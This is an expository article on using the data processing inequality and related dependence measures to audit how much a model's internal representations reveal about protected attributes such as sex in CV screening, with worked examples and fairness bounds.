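# The data processing inequality as a test for leakage of protected attributes from model representations

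## What does the data processing inequality say about a model's representations?

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It states that if a computation uses only a given piece of data, its output can reveal at most as much about any other quantity as the data does.

The data processing inequality applies to machine learning models because they process data, and it matters to people who audit them for privacy or discrimination. An auditor may want to know whether a hiring model has picked up the sex or race of applicants. One way to find out is to compare how much information about that characteristic the model's input and its internal numbers contain. Even before anyone collects data, the theorem guarantees that the internal numbers cannot contain more of this information than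 the input they came from.

### A hiring model without a sex field

Take a company that scores job applications with a language model. The application form has no field for sex, and the company deletes names before the model receives the CV. Four letters describe the set-up:

- S, the protected attribute, is the characteristic whose disclosure or use the auditor is checking. Here it is the applicant's sex.
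- X, the input, is everything the auditor records as given to the model for one applicant. Here it is the text of the CV.
- Z, the representation, is the vector of internal numbers that the model computes for that CV.
- W, the post-processing, is anything that someone computes from Z without going back to the applicant or the CV, such as the model's final score.

A representation can be large. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, has 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,072 numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, averaged these numbers over the whole text to get one vector of 3,072 numbers per layer.

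A CV still contains information about sex after the sex field and names are deleted. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, matched 174,000 men's CVs from American IT firms with 174,000 women's CVs that showed similar education, skills and experience. They then deleted names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "salesman" and "waitress". Given one man's CV and one woman's, a neural network for long documents still ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler classifier, given only an averaged word vector for each CV, did so 68% of the time. The 82% is for the text X and the 68% is for a crude representation Z of that text. The theorem would lead us to expect a lower figure for Z, but the two figures come from different classifiers and so do not test it.

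The remaining clues can be faint. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from profiles that did not state a sex, and varied only the name attached to each profile. After they removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, a classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female for 82.5% of the CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women.

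One reason to look inside a model, even when the CV is available, is that models can learn to encode things nobody trained them to. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a classifier trained to tell men from women in photographs of faces had also learned to recognise race. In the hiring case, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found directions in language models' internal representations that correlated with race and gender. Neutralising those directions reduced differences in interview rates from as much as 12% to below 2.5%. It also reduced the bias that arose when an anonymised CV mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse.

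Leakage means statistical dependence between S and the input, the representation or the output. Auditors usually look for it with a probe, a classifier trained to predict S from X or from Z. For the hiring model, the auditor would collect representations of CVs from applicants whose sex is known, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that somebody could decode sex from Z. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that this does not show that the model relies on that information in its decisions.

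### Mutual information and conditional independence

The data processing inequality concerns mutual information, which depends only on the model and the population of applicants, whereas a probe's accuracy also depends on how well the probe was built.

Start with the uncertainty about S before seeing anything, its entropy H(S). If half the applicants are women, this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Write H(S|X) for the average uncertainty that remains after reading the CV. The mutual information is the difference:

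I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

The mutual information between CVs and sex is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. If 90% of applicants are men, a particular CV can make the reader less sure of the applicant's sex by bringing the odds back to even, but on average over all CVs, the uncertainty cannot rise.

The same formula with Z in place of X gives I(S;Z). Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, try to make this quantity small during training so that nobody can infer a private attribute from the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing is best understood as estimating it. A probe assigns a probability to each possible value of S, and its average logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy) equals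 H(S|Z) plus a penalty for the probe's errors. Subtracting the loss from H(S) therefore gives a number no larger than I(S;Z), so on this view a weaker probe understates leakage more.

The theorem also requires S and Z to be conditionally independent given X, which means that among applicants with identical CVs, the representation is statistically independent of sex. A model that uses only the CV meets this condition because identical CVs produce identical vectors. The condition also holds if the model adds random noise, provided the noise does not depend on the applicant. It is usually written as a Markov chain, S – X – Z, in which all dependence between S and Z passes through X. The condition can fail if the model receives information about the applicant that is not in the recorded input.

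Conditional mutual information, I(S;Z|X), measures departures from the condition S – X – Z. It is the average mutual information between sex and representation within groups of applicants with the same CV. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the condition holds.

### Statement and proof

The data processing inequality is then:

If S – X – Z, then I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

To prove it, ask how much the CV and the representation reveal about sex together, a quantity written I(S;X,Z). Someone who learns the CV first and the representation second gains information in two steps. Someone who learns them in the opposite order also gains it in two steps, and must end up with the same total. This is the chain rule:

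I(S;X,Z) = I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z)

Rearranging gives an identity that holds for any three quantities, whether or not they form a Markov chain:

I(S;Z) − I(S;X) = I(S;Z|X) − I(S;X|Z)

Under the Markov condition, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is subtracted and cannot be negative, so the left-hand side cannot be positive. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) contains the same proof for sorting events into two classes, where the result means that no transformation of the measurements can improve their power to separate the classes.

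The proof also shows that the two sides differ by I(S;X|Z), which is zero when the CV adds nothing about sex for someone who already has the representation. Statisticians then call Z sufficient for S. A one-to-one computation always gives a sufficient Z, since anyone with Z could in principle recover X. But Z can also be sufficient after discarding nearly all of the CV. For example, if Z were a single number, the exact probability that an applicant with this CV is a woman, it would still keep all of the CV's information about sex.

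For language models, equality is the normal case. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard text-generating transformers with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the guarantee can fail under deliberate rounding, but they found no two prompts that shared a vector in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a layer's vectors at all positions. So if Z is the last-position vector of such a model, I(S;Z) equals I(S;X), and Z keeps all the information about sex that was in the CV, even if a particular probe performs badly.

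This equality seems to conflict with practice, where people build representations because they are more useful than raw text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls the theorem sound but very unintuitive for that reason. The two are compatible because mutual information counts everything that an ideal observer with unlimited computing power could extract, however hard the extraction is.

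### An example in bits

Let S be a fair coin, so that H(S) = 1 bit. Let X be a single yes-or-no feature of the CV that matches S 90% of the time. After seeing X, the remaining uncertainty is that of a coin with a 10% chance of one side:

H(S|X) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

Suppose a protected attribute S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the input X matches S 90% of the time, whichever value S takes. Then I(S;X) ≈ 0.531 bits. If the model computes its representation Z by copying X correctly 90% of the time and flipping it otherwise, regardless of S, then Z matches S when both steps preserve the value or both flip it. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. About 0.680 bits of uncertainty about S remain after seeing Z, so I(S;Z) ≈ 0.320 bits.

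Processing X into Z loses about 0.211 bits of information about S. Someone who knows only Z has 0.680 bits of uncertainty about S. If they also see X, their uncertainty drops to 0.469 bits, because Z adds no information about S once X is known. This drop is I(S;X|Z), which equals the loss by the identity.

### Scores, later layers and probes

Whatever the company computes from Z extends the chain to S – X – Z – W. Applying the theorem twice gives

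I(S;W) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X)

If W copies Z with the same error rate, it matches S 75.6% of the time and carries about 0.20 bits of information about S. The model's score, a ranking based on that score and a probe's guess about the applicant's sex can't carry more information about S than Z does. If W also uses the CV directly, it can carry more information about S than Z does, but no more than X does.

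Successive layers of a network also form such a chain, so information about S can only stay the same or fall from one complete layer to the next. *It's How You Ask* probed the average of each layer's word vectors, rather than the complete layer, for whether a text was signed with a woman's or a man's name. The probe did best at layer 5, with 71.7% accuracy. A rise over earlier layers would not conflict with the theorem, because the average at layer 5 depends on all the separate word vectors at layer 4, not on their average alone. Each average is still computed from the text, so none can contain more information about S than the text does.

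An even more direct argument applies to probes. Suppose a probe predicts sex from Z with 80% accuracy, and Z is a fixed function of the CV. Then running the model on the CV and the probe on Z predicts sex from the CV with the same accuracy, so the best possible predictor from the CV must do at least as well.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses this limit as a ceiling against which to compare probe scores. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the best achievable prediction from the input is known exactly. The scores are the share of variance explained, which obeys the same kind of bound. When the data changed, a probe's score on the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the decline came from the data. An auditor who looked only at Z would have attributed the decline to the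 model.

### A relative guarantee

The inequality guarantees that the representation reveals no more about S than the input X does. This bound is relative to the input, so it gives an absolute limit on what the representation reveals only if we already know an upper limit on I(S;X).

That limit can be useless when the input reveals the protected attribute almost completely. The recruitment site Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, but in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) the researchers inferred it from first names. Their method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people, and for those people it scored 99.25 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. If the hiring company forgot to delete first names, I(S;X) would be close to its maximum, and the model could then encode the sex of nearly every applicant and still satisfy the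 inequality.

### Measuring an excess

An auditor may nevertheless find that Z appears to leak more than X. Pimentel and colleagues got a similar result when they compared how much information two kinds of word vector carry about parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT, a language model, gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence, while a fastText vector depends on the word alone. Since the BERT vector in principle identifies the word, it must carry at least as much information as the fastText vector. But in six of the languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data.

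A true excess would be more serious than an estimation error. By the identity, if I(S;Z) really exceeded I(S;X) by 0.1 bits, then I(S;Z|X) would be at least 0.1 bits, and the representation would depend on the applicant's sex by some route that bypasses the recorded CV. Theory rules this out for any model that works from its recorded input alone. But the auditor has only the two estimates, and can't tell from them whether an excess is real or an estimation error.

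## Which dependence measures satisfy the inequality?

Besides mutual information, auditors measure leakage with correlations, distances between two groups' distributions, and scores from the privacy literature. Some of these measures can increase when a model processes its input, even if the model uses no other information. An auditor who relied on one of them could get a higher value for the representation than for the input, and the increase would not be evidence of a hidden source of information.

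Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, violates the inequality because processing can increase it. *On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) gives an example in which X is uniform between −1 and 1 and a second quantity, S, equals 5X³ − 3X. S depends completely on X, but its curve rises, falls and rises again in such a way that its correlation with X is exactly zero. Suppose S is the protected attribute and a model computes Z = 5X³ − 3X from its input X. The correlation with S is then 0 for the input and 1 for the representation, although the model used only X.

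### Rényi's seven postulates

Rényi used the example in a paper about what a good measure of dependence should look like. He proposed seven postulates for a measure δ. In the letters used here, they are:

- **A.** δ(S,Z) has a value for every pair of variables, provided neither is constant. Pearson correlation fails this because it needs finite variances.
- **B.** δ(S,Z) = δ(Z,S). The order of the two variables makes no difference.
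- **C.** δ(S,Z) lies between 0 and 1.
- **D.** δ(S,Z) = 0 exactly when S and Z are independent, so the measure can't miss any form of dependence.
- **E.** δ(S,Z) = 1 if either variable is a function of the other. Rényi called this strict dependence. He considered requiring the value 1 *only* in this case, but thought that too restrictive.
- **F.** One-to-one transformations of S or Z leave δ unchanged. Changing units or cubing every value has no effect.
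- **G.** If S and Z have a joint normal distribution, δ is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation. This fixes the scale.

The absolute value of Pearson correlation satisfies only B, C and G. Maximal correlation, the supremum of the Pearson correlation between any function of S and any function of Z, satisfies all seven. For a point drawn uniformly from a disc, the two coordinates have zero Pearson correlation, but their squares have a correlation of −1/3. Rényi reports that the maximal correlation is 1/3, so no other pair of functions has a stronger correlation.

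Rényi wrote that a second measure, proposed by E. H. Linfoot, also satisfies all seven. It rescales mutual information, measured in nats, to lie between 0 and 1:

L(S,Z) = √(1 − e^(−2I(S;Z)))

Linfoot chose this formula so that L would equal the absolute correlation for normal pairs. But L fails postulate E when S is an attribute such as sex. If half the applicants are women and Z reveals sex perfectly, I(S;Z) is ln 2 and L is √0.75, or about 0.87, but E requires 1. *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence* (Bell, 1962) lists maximal correlation as the only one of Rényi's candidates that satisfies all seven postulates.

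Other measures do satisfy all seven postulates. *Discovering Potential Correlations via Hypercontractivity* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2017) builds a family of them from the hypercontractivity coefficient. For a step from X to Z, this coefficient is the largest possible ratio of I(S;Z) to I(S;X), or the largest share of X's information about any S that Z can retain. Its square root depends on direction, but the average of the square roots in both directions satisfies the postulates.

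The coefficient is easy to confuse with squared maximal correlation. The surviving share can exceed the squared maximal correlation between X and Z, although Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover had claimed that it never does. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) gives a counterexample in which the squared maximal correlation is 0.6 and the surviving share is about 0.611.

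Rényi wrote his postulates for pairs of single numbers, but a representation may contain thousands of numbers. Kim and colleagues point out that only postulate G needs to change for vectors. For jointly normal vectors, their version replaces the correlation in G with the largest correlation between a weighted sum of one vector's entries and a weighted sum of the other's. Maximal correlation still satisfies all the postulates after this change.

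### Maximal correlation when S has two values

Searching over all pairs of functions sounds hopeless, but half the search disappears when S is binary. Code S as 0 or 1. Any function of S then takes at most two values, so it is a straight-line function of S, and correlation ignores straight-line rescaling apart from the sign. Only the function of Z remains to choose. Rényi shows that the best choice is the conditional mean E[S|Z], which here is the probability that S = 1 for someone with representation Z. This gives

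ρₘ(S,Z)² = Var(E[S|Z]) / Var(S)

where ρₘ is maximal correlation. The right-hand side is the share of the variance in S that the best possible probe explains, if we judge probes by squared error. Garg's probe scores were also shares of explained variance, so this quantity is the ceiling for such a score.

Anantharam and colleagues give an equivalent formula for discrete variables, valid whenever at least one of them is binary:

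ρₘ(S,Z)² = Σ p(s,z)² / (p(s)p(z)) − 1

In the earlier example, the input matches a fair-coin S 90% of the time. The probability of S = 1 given the input is either 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16, while the variance of S is 0.25. The best probe therefore explains 64% of the variance of S, and the maximal correlation is 0.8. For the representation that matches S 82% of the time, the best probe explains 41% of the variance, and the maximal correlation is 0.64.

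Processing can't increase this share. Under the Markov condition, the probability of S = 1 given Z is an average of the probabilities given X, taken over the inputs that could have produced that Z, and averaging can't increase variance. Maximal correlation also obeys the inequality when S has more than two values. Under the Markov condition, replacing a function g(Z) with its average given X leaves its covariance with any function of S unchanged and can't increase its variance. This average depends only on X and correlates with any function of S at least as strongly as g(Z) does.

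### A measure that satisfies all seven postulates and breaks the inequality

The data processing inequality does not follow from Rényi's postulates. For example, a measure satisfies the postulates but violates the inequality if it equals the square root of maximal correlation when either variable is discrete, and maximal correlation itself otherwise.

The measure satisfies all seven postulates. Taking a square root leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps other values between them, so A to E still hold. F holds because a one-to-one transformation can't make a discrete variable continuous or a continuous one discrete. G holds because normal variables are continuous.

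Now suppose S is the applicant's age, rescaled to be normally distributed, X is a score, and S and X are jointly normal with correlation 0.3. Both variables are continuous, so the new measure gives 0.30. The model keeps only the sign of X.

To find the maximal correlation between S and this sign, imagine drawing a second score X′ for a person of the same age. The squared maximal correlation equals the average product of the signs of X and X′, by a result that Anantharam and colleagues describe. The two scores have correlation 0.3² = 0.09. For normal variables with correlation r, the average product of the signs is (2/π)·arcsin r. So

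ρₘ(S, sign X) = √((2/π)·arcsin 0.09) ≈ 0.24

Maximal correlation has fallen from 0.30 to 0.24, as it should. But because the sign is discrete, the new measure takes the square root of 0.24, which is about 0.49. The new measure has therefore risen from 0.30 because the model discarded information.

Nobody would choose this measure for an audit, but it shows that checking a measure against Rényi's list is not enough to establish the inequality. The inequality does not imply the list either, since mutual information satisfies the inequality but breaks both C and G, the first because it has no upper limit.

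### Making the inequality a postulate

Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux (2019), in *The Hellinger correlation*, proposed making the inequality itself a requirement. Their postulate P7, the generalised data processing inequality, applies to any dependence measure D:

If S – X – Z, then D(S,Z) ≤ min{D(S,X), D(X,Z)}.

The first part is the comparison an auditor makes. The second is that Z can't depend more on S than on X.

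Rényi's postulate F then follows. Let ψ(X) be a function of the input that keeps all the information X contains about S, so that S and X are independent given ψ(X). Then S – ψ(X) – X is a Markov chain, and P7 gives D(S,X) ≤ D(S,ψ(X)). Because ψ(X) is computed from X, S – X – ψ(X) is also a Markov chain, so P7 gives D(S,ψ(X)) ≤ D(S,X), and therefore D(S,ψ(X)) = D(S,X).

A one-to-one transformation loses no information, so it leaves D unchanged. The same proof shows that D is also unchanged under sufficient functions that discard a lot of information, such as one that returns the exact probability that the applicant is a woman.

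A quick test is to apply a one-to-one transformation to the representation and check whether the measure's value changes. If it does, the measure violates the inequality, because either the transformation or its inverse increases the value. A measure can pass this test and still violate the inequality, as the square-root measure above does. Invariance is also a drawback when an auditor has only a sample, because an invariant measure can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution.

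### The trouble with strict dependence

Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux object that maximal correlation can be computed only in special cases and that it often equals 1 when the two variables have no obviously strong relationship. Bell had identified a cause of the second problem, which is that maximal correlation equals 1 whenever the variables share an event that is neither certain nor impossible.

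Suppose S is an applicant's religion, recorded in several categories, one of which covers 1% of applicants. Suppose also that the representation shows with certainty whether an applicant belongs to that category but nothing else about religion. Maximal correlation is then 1, its highest value, while the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits.

Replacing maximal correlation with another measure won't help if the replacement satisfies both postulate E and the inequality. In the religion example, let Z indicate whether the applicant belongs to the small category. Z is a function of S, so postulate E requires D(S,Z) = 1. If an input X also determines Z, the inequality requires D(S,X) ≥ D(S,Z). So D(S,X) is 1, however little else X reveals about religion.

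Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux criticize postulate E. If one variable is the sine of another, the first can be predicted exactly from the second, but the second cannot be predicted well from the first, because many values have the same sine. They argue that this one-way relationship fits poorly with a symmetric measure. Requiring each variable to be a function of the other would be too narrow, so they propose that a measure should equal 1 when a single underlying random quantity generates both variables and the pair always falls on a proper curve. Their theory covers only continuous variables, so this replacement does not apply to sex or religion.

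When S is binary, maximal correlation is 1 only if the best probe predicts S from Z without error. The only nontrivial events that S can share with Z are S = 1 and S = 0, and a representation that determines either one determines S.

### Leakage has a direction

An auditor wants to know how much the representation reveals about a person's sex. A dependence measure may give a different value for how much the person's sex reveals about the representation.

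Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reject Rényi's symmetry postulate for this reason. They start with an adversary who sees Z and wants to guess some secret U. The secret can be S itself or anything that depends on S, with or without additional randomness, as long as U – S – Z holds. Seeing Z multiplies the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by some factor. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of this factor for the secret that makes it largest. For discrete variables it has a simple formula:

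L(S→Z) = log Σ max P(z|s)

The sum runs over the values of Z, and the maximum over the values of S with positive probability. If S is binary, the sum equals 1 plus the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

Suppose a representation Z contains the applicant's sex S half the time, at random, and a blank otherwise. The maximal leakage from S to Z is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, but from Z to S it is 1 bit. If half the applicants are women, mutual information is 0.5 bits in both directions.

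Maximal leakage obeys the data processing inequality by the same argument as for probes. Anyone who has X can compute Z from it, adding random noise if the model does.

Measures that satisfy the inequality can rank the same two leaks differently. Issa and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two channels leak information about a random 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise gives a fixed output. The second always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first channel and 9 bits for the second, so it ranks the second as worse. But an adversary can guess the secret with probability at least 1/8 from the first channel and only 2⁻⁵⁵ from the second. Maximal leakage is about 61 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second, so it ranks the first as worse.

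Mutual information and maximal leakage both belong to the α-mutual information family, which has an adjustable parameter α. Mutual information is the case α = 1, and maximal leakage is Sibson's version with α at infinity. In *Several Representations of α-Mutual Information and Interpretations as Privacy Leakage Measures*, Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2025) interpret five versions of this family as the gain of a guessing adversary. They use the data processing inequality for three of them, named after Sibson, Augustin and Csiszár, and Lapidoth and Pfister.

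Statisticians have developed directed measures that range from 0, when a target is independent of a predictor, to 1, when the predictor determines the target. The best known is Sourav Chatterjee's rank correlation, which Ansari, Langthaler and colleagues (2023) place in a larger family in *Quantifying and estimating dependence via sensitivity of conditional distributions*. We can apply their idea to the hiring model by drawing two CVs at random and comparing the probabilities that the applicants are women. The further apart these probabilities are on average, the more CVs reveal. Squaring the differences and rescaling gives the share of variance explained. For a binary S, this share equals both Chatterjee's rank correlation and the squared maximal correlation.

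Every member of the family obeys the inequality if S is the target and the model's input or representation is the predictor. Ansari and Fuchs (2026), in *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence*, list two properties that together explain why. First, giving the predictor more information never lowers the measure. Second, additional information leaves it unchanged if that information is irrelevant to the target once the original predictor is known. Write κ(S,Z) for the strength with which Z predicts S. Under the Markov condition,

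κ(S,Z) ≤ κ(S,(X,Z)) = κ(S,X)

The two steps use the two properties in order. Ansari and Fuchs also define an ordering of predictors that obeys the inequality. Chatterjee's coefficient and several measures from 2022 to 2026 never decrease along this ordering, so they obey the inequality too.

The guarantee covers only processing of the predictor. If an auditor instead measured how well S, the applicant's sex, predicts the CV and then the representation, the result could rise. Sex is a poor predictor of the full text of a CV, but if the model reduced that text to a correct guess at the applicant's sex, sex would predict the representation perfectly.

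### Sorting the measures

The largest group of measures that satisfy the inequality is the f-divergences, which compare the actual joint distribution of S and Z with the one they would have if they were independent. An f-divergence applies a convex function that is zero at 1 to the ratio of the two probabilities for each pair of values, then averages the results under independence. Different functions give mutual information, total variation, the squared Hellinger distance (which compares square roots of probabilities) and the mean square contingency. For a binary S, the mean square contingency equals the squared maximal correlation.

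All of them obey the inequality for the same reason. Under the Markov condition, the model's processing turns the joint distribution of S and X into that of S and Z, and the product of the marginals of S and X into the product of the marginals of S and Z. Applying the same processing to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart.

The table shows nine measures for the example above, in which the input matches a fair-coin S 90% of the time and the representation matches it 82% of the time. Total variation and Hellinger distance are measured between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals.

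| Measure | Input X | Representation Z | Always obeys the inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.106 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Maximal correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | 0.64 | 0.41 | Yes, with S as the target |
| Maximal leakage from S | 0.848 bits | 0.714 bits | Yes |
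| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 | No |
| Distance correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 | No |
| HSIC with a linear kernel | 0.040 | 0.026 | No |

All nine fall here, so a measure that satisfies the inequality on one example may still violate it on another. Distance correlation, which compares the distances between people's values of one variable with the distances between their values of the other, violates it on Rényi's cubic. It reaches 1 only for a perfectly linear relationship, so it is below 1 between S and X but rises to 1 between S and Z when the model computes Z = 5X³ − 3X. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations fail on the same example because they reach 1 only when one variable always rises with the other. Strothmann, Dette and Siburg (2022), in *Rearranged dependence measures*, modify these two for continuous variables by rearranging the conditional distributions into increasing order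 before computing the coefficient. The resulting directed measure obeys the inequality.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares similarities, computed with a function called a kernel, instead of distances. With a linear kernel, it is the sum of the squared covariances between S and the numbers in Z. Doubling every number in Z therefore quadruples HSIC without adding information about S, which violates the inequality. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux criticise both HSIC and distance correlation for lacking the invariance that P7 implies. Usable information, which counts only what a limited class of predictors can extract, also fails the inequality.

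Rescaling a measure that satisfies the inequality can produce one that violates it. Mutual information has no fixed maximum for attributes with many values. Dividing it by the smaller of the two entropies, H(S) and H(Z), gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number can increase when the model discards information. Suppose that S is one of four equally common religions, and that the input X reveals only whether it is the first of them, along with at least two bits of irrelevant detail. The mutual information is 0.81 bits and the smaller entropy is H(S) = 2 bits, so the ratio is 0.41. If the model drops the irrelevant detail, the mutual information stays at 0.81 bits, but H(Z) is now 0.81 bits as well, so the ratio rises to 1. Dividing by H(S) alone avoids the problem, because H(S) is the same for the input and the representation.

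## What can such a measure guarantee when the true distribution is known?

Suppose the auditor knows the exact joint distribution of sex, CVs and representations, so there is nothing to estimate. A measure that obeys the inequality then supports two claims. One is the relative guarantee described earlier, that Z reveals no more about S than X does. The other is an absolute bound, that Z reveals no more about S than a stated amount, such as 0.02 nats. The relative guarantee holds for any model whose only source of information about S is X, but the absolute bound also depends on how the model turns X into Z.

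### The relative guarantee

If the hiring model computes Z from the CV alone, S – X – Z is a Markov chain, and the relative guarantee holds for every measure that satisfies the inequality. The auditor can establish that Z depends only on the CV by tracing the model's inputs, without training a probe or collecting data on anyone's sex.

But the guarantee rules out very little when the input reveals a lot about the protected attribute, as the example of first names showed. If the best possible classifier can tell an applicant's sex from the CV with 95% accuracy, for men and women alike, then even a hiring rule that accepts 95% of men and 5% of women is consistent with the guarantee.

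### The absolute bound

The auditor needs the value of the measure on Z itself to get an absolute bound. The inequality guarantees that the measure is no higher for anything computed from Z, including the model's score, an attacker's guess and the predictions of a classifier that another company trains later.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) describes an arrangement in which this is useful. A credit bureau transforms people's records, a bank uses the transformed records to make lending decisions, and a government authority oversees both. The bureau can give the authority a bound that holds whatever the bank does with the records. If the authority instead judged the records by how unfair the bank's own classifier was, the bank would have an incentive to use a weak classifier.

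The bound applies only to decisions based on Z alone. If the bank adds customers' first names from another database, its decisions can depend on sex to the extent that the names reveal it.

### The largest gap in decisions

For a binary S, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z can be interpreted directly in terms of decisions. When the groups are equal in size, this distance is twice the one in the table above, which is between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals.

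Let a(z) be the probability that some classifier gives a positive decision to a person with representation z. The gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions is

gap = Σ a(z) [P(z|S=1) − P(z|S=0)]

Since a(z) must lie between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when a(z) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance, TV, which is therefore the largest gap that any classifier using only Z can produce.

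The same rule is also the best attack on S. An attacker guesses S = 1 whenever z is more common in that group. The attack's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is

½ [P(guess 1|S=1) + 1 − P(guess 1|S=0)] = (1 + TV)/2

McNamara and colleagues prove the equivalent result for error rates, that the gap is at most 1 minus twice the lowest achievable balanced error. In the earlier example, where Z matches a fair-coin S 82% of the time, the best attack has a balanced accuracy of 82%. The largest gap is therefore 0.64, which occurs when a classifier accepts 82% of one group and 18% of the other.

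### From mutual information to decisions

An auditor who knows only the mutual information I(S;Z) needs a further step to bound the gap in decision rates between groups. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that researchers often cite the data processing inequality as a reason to expect similar decision rates when I(S;Z) is small. By itself, the inequality shows only that the decision carries no more information about S than Z does, which implies nothing about the size of the gap.

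The missing step is short when the two groups are equal in size. Let P₁ and P₀ be the groups' distributions of Z, and let M be the average of the two. Mutual information is then

I(S;Z) = ½ KL(P₁‖M) + ½ KL(P₀‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, taken under the one named first. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that this divergence in nats is at least twice the squared total variation distance. P₁ and P₀ each lie at a distance of TV/2 from their average M, so

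I(S;Z) ≥ 2 (TV/2)² = TV²/2, and therefore TV ≤ √(2I)

Mutual information of 0.02 nats thus caps the gap at 0.20, and 0.005 nats caps it at 0.10. To halve the cap, a designer has to cut the information to a quarter. At such small values, the gap can nearly reach the cap. For example, a representation that matches S 60% of the time in both groups carries 0.0201 nats and has a gap of exactly 0.20.

If a share π of people have S = 1, the same steps give TV ≤ √(I / (2π(1 − π))). The table shows the largest gap this formula allows.

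| Mutual information | Equal groups | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.20 | 0.33 | No limit |
| 0.005 nats | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Small groups get weak protection because mutual information is an average over everyone. In the earlier example, 1% of applicants belonged to a religion, and the representation showed with certainty which applicants they were, yet the mutual information was only 0.08 bits, or about 0.056 nats. An employer could use that representation to reject every member of the religion and nobody else, which is a gap of 1 in rejection rates.

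Gupta and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for groups of any size and extend it to attributes with more than two values. Their limit on the gap is about twice as loose as it needs to be, because they use the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the groups, which is twice the total variation distance. For groups of equal size, 0.02 nats of mutual information would cap the gap at about 0.40 instead of 0.20. They also trained representations of US census records with different penalties on mutual information. The gap fell as the information fell, and the information always stayed above the minimum that their theorem requires for the observed gap.

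McNamara and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the remaining uncertainty, H(S|Z):

gap ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(H(S|Z)) / max(P(S=1), P(S=0))

Here h⁻¹ converts an entropy in bits back into a probability of at most ½. In the 82% example, H(S|Z) is 0.680 bits and h⁻¹ gives 0.18, so the bound is 0.64, which equals the true gap. The formula √(2I) gives 0.67. But the entropy bound can be much looser when the groups differ in size. If 10% of applicants are women and Z is independent of sex, the true gap is zero but the entropy bound is 0.89.

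Requiring zero mutual information can make a representation useless. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) instead requires I(S;Z) to be at most some chosen ε, and describes a class of cases in which ε = 0 leaves nothing useful. The running example belongs to this class. Its input X is a single yes-or-no feature that matches S 90% of the time, so the probability of S = 1 given Z is 0.1 + 0.8 × P(X=1|Z). If Z is independent of S, this probability must equal 0.5 for every value of Z, so P(X=1|Z) must also be 0.5. Z then contains no information about X and can't help with any task that depends on X.

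### An early audit

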